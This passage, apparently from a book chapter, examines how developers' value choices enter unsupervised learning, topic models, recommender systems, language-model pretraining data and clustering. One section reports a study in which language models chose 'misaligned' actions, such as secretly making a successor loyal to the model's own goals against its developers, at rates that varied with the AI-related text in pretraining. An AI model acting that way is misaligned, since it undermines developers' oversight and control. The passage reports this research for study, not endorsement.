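To test existing methods, the researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. They compared six methods, all based on a network that compresses each image into ten numbers and then rebuilds it. Each method added its own penalty to encourage disentanglement. The researchers tried six strengths of each penalty and, for each strength, 50 random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training.

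On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one. Measures that needed no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the high-scoring runs. Settings that scored best on one data set matched or beat a random choice on another only 59% of the time.

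The seed therefore strongly influenced the outputs, although nobody had a moral reason to prefer one seed to another. Recognising a good result required human judgement, because someone had to say what the true factors were. That decision is harmless for toy cars. With photographs of people, someone might have to decide whether skin colour and lighting count as separate factors, and a system that confused them could work badly for some people.

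Labels do not remove the need for judgement either. A longer study from the same project, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), found that a representation can count as disentangled by one score but not by another. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), lists further studies on fairness, realistic settings and correlated data. The theorem assumes independent factors, but in records about people, factors such as age and illness are correlated. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without the independence assumption.

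### Topic models

Analysts also compress text. A topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. An analyst sets the number of topics, and the program adjusts the mixtures and the lists to make the words in the texts probable. A Facebook post might be 70% topic 4 and 30% topic 9. The program does not name the topics, so a person may decide to call topic 4 football if its most probable words are "goal", "match" and "team".

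In *Unsupervised by any other name*, Bechmann and Bowker (2019) used such a model to study what people see in their Facebook news feeds, and identified where humans made decisions in the process. Researchers chose the number of topics, named them, discarded material that they thought carried no meaning, and translated text into a single language. They also cleaned the data with an idea of what a "meaningful" cluster would look like. Bechmann and Bowker conclude that a seemingly unsupervised model becomes "extremely supervised". They found decisions at the same stages in a supervised project, whose developers trained a network to guess from a photograph whether a woman or a man had uploaded it and allowed only those two answers.

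The topic model was not "supervised" in the technical sense, because nobody gave it correct answers to learn from. Human decisions are also not necessarily value judgements. Translating all the texts into one language is best described as a practical choice, since it makes them easier to model together, but it loses nuances of the original languages. Setting a small number of topics is also practical, but a small group's concerns may disappear into a broader topic without anyone noticing. Bechmann and Bowker think such choices may leave marginalised groups underrepresented. However, they offer the two projects as illustrations and do not compare the results with and without each decision. Their study is therefore better evidence that people make choices than that those choices changed the outputs in a harmful way.

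An analyst's expectations can influence the naming of topics more than any other step. *Topic models do not model topics* warns that the data and settings do not fully determine the results, that analysts cannot test a model against a reasonable number of alternatives, and that people tend to see patterns they already believe in. An analyst who expects to find political anger may unknowingly read it into an ambiguous list of words.

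Bechmann and Bowker also argue that leaving out categories such as race and gender makes it impossible to correct for discrimination later. Fair PCA has the same problem, because an analyst cannot calculate a group's loss without knowing who belongs to it.

### Recommending what is already popular

Services that recommend films, songs or books often use collaborative filtering. They start from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most entries are missing because each user has rated only a few of the items. The program predicts what a user will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes, without using any information about what the items contain. One version, matrix factorisation, compresses the table by giving each user and each item a short list of numbers, chosen so that combining a user's list with an item's list roughly reproduces the known ratings. The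 program then combines the lists in the same way to predict the missing ratings.

Stinson's *Algorithms are not neutral* (2021) uses collaborative filtering to argue that algorithms can be biased apart from any bias in their data or designers. The method cannot recommend a new item because it has no ratings, a limitation known as the cold-start problem. It also has popularity bias, recommending popular items more than their usefulness to the user warrants.

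For example, suppose a program recommends the book liked by the most people among a reader's ten closest matches. Eight of the ten have read a bestseller, and four of them liked it. Two have read a little-known novel, and both liked it. The program recommends the bestseller because it has four likes to the novel's two, although only half of those who read it liked it. If the reader then buys and rates the bestseller, it will have even more ratings next time.

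There is reason for some caution about the little-known novel, since two readers provide little evidence. Popularity can also be informative. *Fairness in Music Recommender Systems* notes that it can be considered either a problem or a desired feature, because a song's popularity in a community gives some information about its relevance.

Stinson describes the cold-start problem and popularity bias as "unintended side-effects" of the design. So the original choice was practical, and the designers probably didn't notice its effect on less popular items. That effect matters morally because people with unusual tastes or needs often belong to groups that are already marginalised. Stinson mentions non-Christians who complain about being recommended Christmas films every November, and imagines a cycle in which films by and for minorities get few recommendations, sell badly and leave their makers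 unable to fund new ones. The published version, *Algorithms are not neutral* (2022), argues that such statistical biases can lead directly to discrimination.

Collaborative filtering can avoid popularity bias. *Hidden Author Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) compared several methods. Most recommended books that were more popular on average than those the users had rated, and increased the share of American authors. Three versions of matrix factorisation did neither. All the methods used the same ratings, so the difference came from the algorithms. Developers can also change the ratings. *EquiRate* proposes adding ratings to balance popular and less popular items.

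Researchers have discussed popularity bias since at least 2004, so a company that keeps a strongly biased method today can hardly call it an oversight. The company may have a good practical reason, such as a lack of ratings for obscure books, but it is also weighing that reason against the interests of readers who want those books and the authors who write them.

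## Training language models on unlabelled text

A language model, like a program that recommends books, learns mostly from what is common in its data. Developers first train it to predict how ordinary text continues, which they call pretraining, and then train it further on example conversations and feedback. Pretraining involves value choices even though nobody labels the text, because somebody has to decide which text to use.

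### Learning the frequencies of a text

A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model gives each possible next token a probability. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, which is the same loss as for hospital records.

Suppose the words "A good parent is" occur many times in the text, followed by "strict" in a share f of cases and by "patient" in the rest. If the model gives "strict" a probability of q, its average loss at that point is

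−f ln q − (1 − f) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this formula is −f/q + (1 − f)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = f. If f is 0.7, for example, the loss is 0.611 at q = 0.7, 0.632 at q = 0.6 and 0.639 at q = 0.8. A model that minimises the loss therefore reproduces the frequencies of its training text.

Those frequencies depend on how developers mix their sources. Suppose old childcare manuals complete the sentence with "strict" 90% of the time and a recent parents' forum does so 50% of the time. If each source supplies half of the sentence's occurrences, the model learns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. If the manuals supply only a quarter, it learns 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 60%. When the surrounding text identifies the source, the model can learn each source's figure separately, so the mixture matters most when a prompt gives no such clue.

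Developers cannot use the loss alone to choose the mixture of training text. The loss measures how well a model fits a given text, and a model could bring it close to zero on a text that only repeats one sentence.

### Sources, languages and copies

Most training text comes from the web, usually from the monthly snapshots of a project called Common Crawl. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a current open mixture of training text containing about 450 billion tokens. Roughly 80% of them come from web pages, and most of the rest come from code, scientific papers and mathematics.

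The web represents some writers more than others. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a collection of 365 million English pages from a 2019 snapshot of the web. In a sample, 51.3% of pages were on servers in the United States. India has tens of millions of English speakers but had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, although a server's location is an imperfect guide to who wrote the page.

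Developers then choose which languages to keep. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes discarding about half of all documents because they were not in English. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, the developers kept only web pages that a classifier confidently identified as English or Chinese.

Next, developers remove copies, partly because models otherwise memorise passages and repeat them word for word. This also changes how often a word follows a given phrase. Suppose 100 pages contain "A good parent is", and 90 of them continue with "strict", but 80 of those 90 are copies of one article. Keeping only one copy of the article lowers the frequency of "strict" from 90% to 52% (11 of 21 pages). Neither figure is the uniquely correct frequency, since the first counts pages and the second counts distinct texts. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which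 presents a family of Portuguese models, describes removing copies only within each Common Crawl snapshot, so a page that stays online for years can count many times.

### Quality filters

OpenAI selected web pages to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, using a classifier that scored how closely they resembled Wikipedia, books and pages popular on the forum site Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers.

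Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas, scored higher, but each effect was small. When local house prices were twice as high, the average score was about one percentage point higher, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The topic mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

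When Gururangan and colleagues scored about 17,600 news articles, they found no significant difference in scores between reliable and unreliable outlets. OpenAI could therefore have defended the filter as a way of removing junk, but not as a way of selecting true statements. The researchers did not train language models on the filtered text, so their study establishes whose writing such a filter would tend to exclude, but not how the exclusion would change a model's outputs.

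Developers now use more elaborate filters. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the widely used web collection DCLM-Baseline contains the 10% of pages that a classifier ranked highest in a larger set. The OPEN-1B mixture combines it with pages that another classifier rated as educational, using a cut-off that keeps only about a quarter of those. The JoyAI developers scored documents on criteria including factual accuracy, grammar, depth and safety. The Tucano 2 developers used a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba to rate the educational quality and toxicity of Portuguese pages, then trained smaller classifiers to imitate its ratings.

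The usual justification is that models trained on the selected pages perform better. That can be a good epistemic reason, but performance is always measured on particular tasks. DCLM was tuned heavily on benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics and academic knowledge. Training on a well-written family memoir may do little to raise those scores.

Later developers often inherit these decisions. The OPEN-1B team relied on the original creators' quality filters, as did *EngGPT2* (2026). In Ward's terms, the first team's value can cause features of a later team's model without motivating the later team.

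### Blocklists

A blocklist is a list of words or websites that developers use to decide which pages to discard. C4's creators dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without this filter, using a statistical model to guess each page's dialect from its vocabulary.

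| Most likely dialect | Share of pages removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

Only 31% of a sample of the excluded pages fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science or law.

However, the blocklist was not the main reason African American English was rare in C4. The dialect made up 0.07% of the final collection. If the blocklist removed 42% of the text in that dialect, its share beforehand was still only about 0.11%. Most of the imbalance must come from the web itself, C4's other filters and errors in the dialect model.

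Developers who use a blocklist must weigh the risk of keeping harmful pages against the risk of losing harmless ones. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports setting thresholds by hand and accepting the loss of many harmless websites in order to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained models. This choice illustrates the argument from inductive risk as applied to unlabelled data, with safety as the stated reason. Practice varies. The final version of the filtering system described in *FLUX* (2026) has no bad-words filter, although two simpler versions had one, while the JoyAI developers added a special classifier for sensitive content.

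### Mixture weights and tokens

After filtering, developers decide how often each source appears in training. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family of models, they set weights for topics and repeated the best-rated pages within each source. This produced better results than discarding pages below a cut-off. It also means that the model may train on one page several times and another only once because of how someone defined quality.

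The tokeniser also affects the mixture. It usually has single tokens for sequences that are frequent in a sample of text, and splits rarer words into pieces. Suppose one language needs one token per word and another needs two. A mixture with equal numbers of tokens in each will contain half as many words of the second language as of the first. The designers may have built the tokeniser purely for efficiency, but speakers of the second language will get a model trained on less text in their language.

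### Changing only the training text

Researchers have trained otherwise similar models on different text to find out whether such choices affect outputs. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about areas of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their stronger filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a technical blocklist, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

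On one form of test, the filtered models scored no better than chance on the removed topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. This ignorance withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant science, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to remove safeguards that developers add after pretraining. But the filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt.

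Safety is the reason to prevent a model from learning true facts about viruses, since accuracy alone would not justify it. The choice changes what the model can answer. This is a clear example of the moderate claim about values in a method without labels.

Filtering training text seems to limit what a model knows more effectively than it changes how the model behaves. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can arise without such a set.

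In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how models' conduct changed when only the training text about AI changed. They built four models of the same size. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI by replacing 9.3% of the documents in the main phase of training. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. One model's documents showed the systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

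The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. In one scenario, the model could make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the models picked the "misaligned" option, which would serve an AI's own ends against its developers' wishes.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the artificial documents | Other scenarios |
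|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. Developers of an ordinary model do not choose to teach it about fictional AI villains, but leaving the stories in makes the model more likely to pick the misaligned option, as the first two rows show.

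These models were small by current standards, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. Other evidence is more mixed. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) changed only the last part of pretraining in models with a billion parameters. This affected how the models responded to later training, but exploratory tests of their values found no effect that persisted when the measurement method changed.

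### Whether a faithful model is only a mirror

A developer could accept these results and still deny that the model contains values, arguing that it only reproduces what people wrote. On this view, anyone who dislikes the model's output should object to the original writing instead.

The defence leaves open which text the model should mirror. A model that completes "A good parent is" with "strict" 70% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time may both accurately reflect the different mixtures of text they were trained on. For example, Dodge and colleagues found that in C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mentioned "Arab". This gap of 7.5 percentage points was only 4.5 in articles from *The New York Times*, and there was no gap in articles from Al Jazeera. A question-answering model built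 on C4 showed a bias in the same direction, though the researchers did not prove that the text caused it.

A language model can't be trained on everything people have written, because nobody can collect it all, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, or even take a random sample of it. Anyone who could would still have to decide whether to count pages, distinct texts, authors or readers. Averaging the loss over tokens gives a person who writes ten times as much ten times the influence. That weighting is reasonable for predicting the next token on the web, but it would be a strange way to find out what people think.

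The measure of fidelity also affects where a model goes wrong. No real model matches its text perfectly, and errors raise the average loss least when they fall on rare material. Developers also have to turn the model's probabilities into words. If a chatbot always gives the most likely continuation, a 70% majority in the text becomes 100% of its answers. Developers can soften this with a setting called temperature, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two continuations have probabilities of 70% and 30%, T = 1 leaves them unchanged, while T = 0.5 raises the first to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%.

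Training can also exaggerate a majority in the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers. They trained three pretrained models on sets of answers in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. When the models answered directly, they favoured the larger group's answers by more than that group's share of the training examples. This remained true when the researchers compared full probabilities, so counting only each model's top answer does not fully explain the exaggeration. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The experiment used small sets of opinions to train models that had already been pretrained, so the exaggeration may be weaker or stronger in pretraining.

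Developers need not share, or even know about, the opinions their model reproduces, so the mirror defence is partly right. But it does not show that they made no choice, because they selected the text, the weights and the method of turning probabilities into answers.

### What later training changes

Another reply is that developers' values enter mainly after pretraining. Developers first train the model on example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then collect judgements from people, or from another AI system, about which of two answers is better. Often they train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers decide what the examples and judgements should encourage, so this seems the obvious stage for values to enter.

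The mathematics gives a first reason for doubt. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of such training:

new probability = (1/Z) × old probability × exp(β × reward).

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the last factor is twice as large for "patient" as for "strict". The model that started at 70% for "strict" ends at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or 54%. The model that started at 60% ends at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. After identical feedback, "strict" is the more likely word in the first model and "patient" in the second. A strong enough reward would make "patient" more likely in both. If the factor were ten times as large for "patient", its probability would be 81% in the first model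 and 87% in the second.

A reward model can inherit leanings from the pretrained language model that developers normally build it from. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, one Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest. One Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human judgements. Across 27 versions of this prompt, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern was reversed across another 27 prompts that asked for something bad, such as the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized. The researchers found the same pattern in the underlying pretrained models.

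The researchers also trained new reward models under identical conditions. The gap between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma narrowed early in training, but largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Models from a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that much data. One-word answers are a narrow test. Llama and Gemma also differ in more than their training text, so the study does not identify which design choice produced the leaning. It does show that models already have leanings when later training begins.

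*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) also provides good evidence for the other side. It tracked the positions that models took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning changed these positions quickly, in directions that depended on the examples. After training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an older chatbot, one model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. After training on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Both sets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

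Further training on standard sets of human or AI judgements changed the model's expressed values little, because the answers judged better and worse usually differed in style and rarely in the values they expressed. When the researchers made the two answers take opposite sides, one common training method shifted the model's position substantially, while another barely changed it.

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a Google DeepMind team found that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the released models on safety tests. The team warns against extending the finding to other model families.

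How much of an earlier leaning survives later training depends on the method. Liu and colleagues gave models strong political leanings and then tried to remove them. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of opinions succeeded. Training on comparisons between answers changed the leanings little unless the new data clearly favoured the opposing group, and some sequences of methods could not restore balance with any mixture of opinions. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, identical later training did not remove the effect of the pretraining text either. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining also included text about well-behaved AI. The later training did not target these risks, so training that did might close more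 of the gap.

The claim that values enter mainly in later training is therefore too strong, though that stage can change a model's stated opinions a great deal. Developers also make deliberate choices about pretraining, as when O'Brien and colleagues removed hazardous biology from the pretraining text. And later training does not always have the effect developers intend. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often does surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model.

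## Whether supervised and unsupervised methods differ

People make value choices both with labels and without them, but labels could still affect how many such choices there are, or how easily outsiders can detect them. There are three main positions on this:

- Unsupervised methods are less value-laden, because nobody tells them the answer.
- There is no difference in kind, because people make much the same choices either way.
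- Unsupervised methods are harder to hold to account, because nothing outside them marks an output as wrong.

### Finding a difference without looking for it

In a rare philosophical study of unsupervised learning, published in 2023, David Watson gives a good argument for trusting methods that don't use labels. Suppose researchers measure gene expression, meaning how active each gene is, in treated and untreated people. If a clustering program separates the two groups without data on who was treated, Watson thinks this is arguably better evidence that the treatment affects gene expression than the success of a model trained to tell the groups apart. Only the trained model is built on the hypothesis that the groups differ.

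Suppose that six of 12 people received a treatment that has no effect, and that researchers measure 20,000 genes. For any gene, there are 924 possible sets of six people with the highest values, and two of these separate the treated and untreated groups perfectly. Each gene therefore has a 1 in 462 chance of separating the groups by luck, and about 43 genes should do so. A program that searches for a distinguishing gene will probably find one. But a program that splits the 12 people into two groups of six without using the treatment labels has only a 1 in 462 chance of matching the treatment groups by luck.

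Researchers can remove much of this advantage by testing the trained model on new people, since a gene that separated the first 12 people by luck will usually fail to separate the next 12.

A dispute about male and female brains raises the same issue. Models trained on labelled scans can predict a person's sex more often than chance, although *Not so binary or generalizable* (Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues, 2025) points out that one widely publicised model misclassified 18% of participants. *Analysis of Human Brain Structure* (Joel, Persico and colleagues, 2018) used clustering programs that ignored sex to sort 2,176 brains into two to ten groups. The common groups contained similar shares of men and women, and a man and a woman were almost as likely to be in the same group as two people of the same sex.

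In *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, Ward (2026) argues that male and female brains are not natural kinds, which are groups that reflect the structure of nature rather than people's interests. Ward warns against confusing supervised classification with scientific classification, and thinks some unsupervised methods might help identify natural kinds if researchers use them cautiously.

However, clustering can miss large differences. Del Giudice, in *Binary thinking about the sex binary*, notes that clustering pictures of faces also tends to produce mixed groups, even though people can tell male from female faces with high accuracy. One reason is that people differ in so many ways. Suppose there are 100 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that men's and women's averages differ by 0.3 on each. Someone who knew these averages could add up the small differences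 and classify about 93% of people correctly. But the typical straight-line distance between two people is about 14.1 if they are the same sex and 14.5 if not, so a program that groups people by distance could easily overlook the difference.

Clustering is designed to find the divisions that stand out most, given the chosen measurements and their weights, while a supervised classifier is trained to find any pattern that predicts the label. A researcher who hoped to find no important sex difference might therefore prefer clustering, and one who hoped to find a difference might prefer a classifier. Leaving out the labels removes one hypothesis from the calculation, but the researcher's values can still influence the choice of method.

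### What users still supply

Watson does not conclude that unsupervised methods are objective. Their results depend on several things that users supply:

- The data. About 80% of participants in studies that search the whole genome for links to traits have white European ancestry, compared with 16% of the world's population.
- The number of groups. Users of k-means may try too few values, and users of hierarchical clustering often decide by eye where to cut the tree.
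- Other settings, such as the distance measure and the maximum number of rounds. For neural networks that compress or generate data, users also set the architecture, the penalties and the rule for stopping. They often keep arbitrary defaults.
- The interpretation of the result.

Clustering programs do not usually test whether the data contain distinct groups, so they may return three groups when there is only one. *Position* (2026) argues that human supervision also enters models that learn from unlabelled images, through the data and the learning objective.

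Supervised methods need most of the same inputs as unsupervised ones, which is the best argument that there is no difference in kind. They also need a target variable with correct labels. Clustering has no target variable, so nobody has to choose, for example, between predicting cost and predicting illness, and values have one fewer important way to enter.

Self-supervised learning blurs the distinction between supervised and unsupervised methods, because it makes labels out of the data. Suppose a doctor enters a diagnosis of pneumonia in a patient's record. A supervised model could use that entry as its label, and a model that predicts the next entry could use it too, with the same loss function. Both models would depend on the doctor's judgement, but the supervised model's developers chose to predict pneumonia, while the other model predicts every entry. If there are 200 routine laboratory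 results for each diagnosis and all entries count equally, the laboratory results will contribute 200 times as many terms to the loss as the diagnoses.

Other methods are also hard to classify. Joel and colleagues trained a program on brains of one sex only, then used it to judge whether new brains of either sex were "normal". They call this unsupervised because the program had no information about what an anomalous brain would look like, but they needed to know people's sex to choose the training data. After training on women's brains, the program classified women's brains as normal only 1.09 times as often as men's.

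### Whether the methods only return their users' assumptions

Watson gives three replies to the objection that unsupervised methods are vacuous. According to this objection, if users supply so much, the methods only work out the consequences of their users' choices.

The first is that programs can search far more data than people can, and may find patterns that nobody expected. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2025) gives examples such as finding common patterns of gene expression and studying how galaxies are distributed. Watson thinks it doesn't matter that someone could in principle have reached the same results with pen and paper.

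This is a good answer to the objection that the methods add nothing, because people often do not know what their own assumptions imply. A new pattern may still be misleading, however. Sterkenburg accepts the answer in a commentary on Watson's paper, and adds that the groups do not even follow logically from the distances the user supplies, since the algorithm involves further choices.

For example, a research consortium compared gene expression in 13 tissues from humans and mice, and found that the samples grouped mostly by species. This was surprising because in earlier studies, samples of the same tissue had grouped together across species. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, found that the laboratory had sequenced the samples in five batches, only one of which contained both species. After they corrected for batch differences,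 the samples grouped largely by tissue. Their correction used each sample's species and tissue, so the new grouping depended partly on labels.

The researchers had not expected the original grouping, so it did not simply reproduce their assumptions. But it probably reflected how the laboratory had processed the samples more than how genes work.

Watson's second reply is that only a narrow range of distance measures is defensible. A user could invent a measure that produces any grouping they like, but most people use a few simple ones, and critics would notice a contrived one. The gene-expression case gives this some support, because Gilad and Mizrahi-Man got broadly similar results with other distance measures and clustering methods. But the alternatives also agreed before the correction, when the samples grouped by species, so agreement between distance measures does not help if a flaw in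 the data affects them all.

A designer who uses a standard distance measure must still choose the features and units. Changing a unit can change the groups even when the distance measure stays the same, as in the example of the hospital's four patients. Watson's reply therefore rules out many contrived groupings, but it does not show that the remaining choices are unimportant.

Sterkenburg worries that choosing the right inputs largely determines the result, leaving little for the clustering algorithm itself to contribute. According to Mollema's *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (2024), Watson's *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary* (2023) answers that the choices people make before and after running the program should count as part of the algorithm. This helps to defend clustering as a method of discovery, but it makes the algorithm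 harder to defend as neutral, because any values needed to justify the choice of units then become part of the algorithm too.

Sterkenburg also objects that clustering lacks clear criteria of success. Watson proposes stability, meaning that similar groups should appear when analysts repeat the clustering on random subsets of the data, and generalisation, meaning that the groups should carry over to new cases. These tests can expose groups that are due to chance. But a grouping caused by differences between laboratory batches could also be stable, since those differences would be present in most random subsets.

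### Checking groups against outside evidence

Watson's third reply is that researchers rarely rely on unsupervised methods alone. In cancer research, for example, they may sort tumours into proposed subtypes, then test whether patients with different subtypes survive for different lengths of time. If the sorting did not use survival data, a difference in survival gives the subtypes some independent support.

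The check has to be independent. Suppose 100 patients' potassium levels follow a single bell curve, and k-means divides them into a lower and an upper half. The averages of the two halves will be about 1.6 standard deviations apart, which is around 13 times the standard error that an ordinary test would use. The difference will look overwhelming, although the analyst has only cut one group in two. Measuring another 100 patients will not help if the analyst also splits them by potassium.

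Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found that ordinary tests give far too many false positives on groups found by clustering, even when researchers use separate data sets to define the groups and to test them. They developed a test that accounts for the use of the data in choosing the hypothesis. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) extends this work to cases where researchers must also estimate how the measurements vary together.

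Comparing survival avoids this problem, but the result may still mean little. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested whether sets of genes were related to survival in 295 patients. By the usual standard, about 5% of irrelevant sets should pass, but 77% of randomly chosen sets did, as did more than 90% of those with over 100 genes. Even a set of genes linked to the effects of laughing after a meal predicted survival. The main explanation is that the activity of many genes is related to how fast cells are dividing, a well-known predictor of breast cancer outcomes.

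Venet and colleagues also found that 28 of 47 published gene sets did not predict survival significantly better than random sets of the same size. They did not study clustering, but tumour subtypes based on gene expression could easily have the same problem. Researchers should therefore check whether their groups predict survival better than groups based on random genes.

The check is much stronger when it is repeated on new patients. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* used over five million randomly generated gene sets. Of these, 1,138 were associated with patients' outcomes in each of three cohorts, but none of the 1,138 were associated with outcomes in a fourth.

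Outside checks are the best reply to the vacuity objection because they can show that the user's assumptions are wrong. But someone has to choose what to check. Subtypes that predict survival well may predict pain or response to treatment badly, so choosing between groupings may mean deciding which outcome matters most. That decision is much like choosing a target variable, except that it happens after the grouping.

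### Finding mistakes

Unsupervised methods seem harder to hold to account because a clustering has no correct answers to check it against. If a supervised model wrongly predicts that a patient won't need intensive care, the patient can point to the record to show the error, but a patient placed in the wrong group has no such evidence.

Mistakes in unsupervised models may also spread further. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for models that gave right answers for the wrong reasons, like the horse Clever Hans, which seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. They took PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images without diagnostic labels for the task, and trained a classifier on top of it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

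The classifier was 88.6% accurate when people with and without COVID-19 were weighted equally. The X-rays came from two collections. The classifier got every image from one collection right, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the people without COVID-19 in the other. PubMedCLIP had treated some COVID-19 images as similar because they had similar text on them. Other classifiers built on PubMedCLIP could inherit this flaw, whereas a flaw in an ordinary supervised model may affect only one task.

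Kauffmann and colleagues found a similar problem in a program that looks for defects in manufactured goods by comparing them with images of good ones. The program relied partly on irrelevant fine detail in the images. When the researchers switched to a better resizing method, which removed some of this detail, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%.

These examples support the worry about accountability only up to a point. The researchers needed labels to measure the errors, but not to discover the reliance on text, which they found with a technique that traces which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. Supervised tests can also miss the most important mistake. The health-care model that predicted cost did well when tested on cost, and only a comparison with illness, the same kind of outside check that a clustering needs, exposed the problem.

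### Three uses of the hospital's records

The table compares the three ways a hospital could use its records.

| Use | What people choose | Who can see the choice | What would reveal a bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting intensive care (supervised) | The target, labels, features and costs of errors | Doctors and managers can judge the target if someone tells them what it is. | Errors on new patients reveal poor predictions. Revealing a bad target takes a comparison with another outcome, such as death. |
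| Sorting patients into groups (unsupervised) | The features, units, distance measure and number of groups | Usually only the analysts, since doctors may see just the finished groups and their names | The groups change when the units do, or fail to predict outcomes that analysts left out of the grouping. |
| Predicting the next entry (self-supervised) | The records, tokens, weights and later uses | Usually only the developers, who may work for another company | Errors on new records reveal poor predictions. Revealing a bad choice of records or tokens takes tests of each later use. |

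Supervised and unsupervised methods differ in kind only in whether they have correct answers to learn from, and in which question those answers address. In supervised learning, people choose a question and supply the answers. Clustering has no correct answers, so no one can calculate an error rate without an outside standard. Self-supervised learning on hospital records has millions of correct answers, but they only show what comes next in a record, which is rarely what the hospital wants to know.

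The other differences are matters of degree. Outsiders usually find choices about units or tokens harder to notice than a choice of target, and bad ones often take more work to discover, but analysts can publish these choices and test alternatives. How much a method depends on moral or social values varies more with its use than with whether it has labels. Reading digits on mail raises few moral questions, although it requires labels. Dividing a town into school districts raises many, even though no labels are needed.

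## How far design choices determine the outputs

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will need intensive care. If it trains the model again with the same data and settings but a different random starting point, some patients will get a different prediction. If another team builds its own model with other features and another loss function, many patients will still get the same one. The designers' choices are therefore only part of what shapes the outputs. At least four things do:

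- Deliberate choices, such as predicting illness instead of cost.
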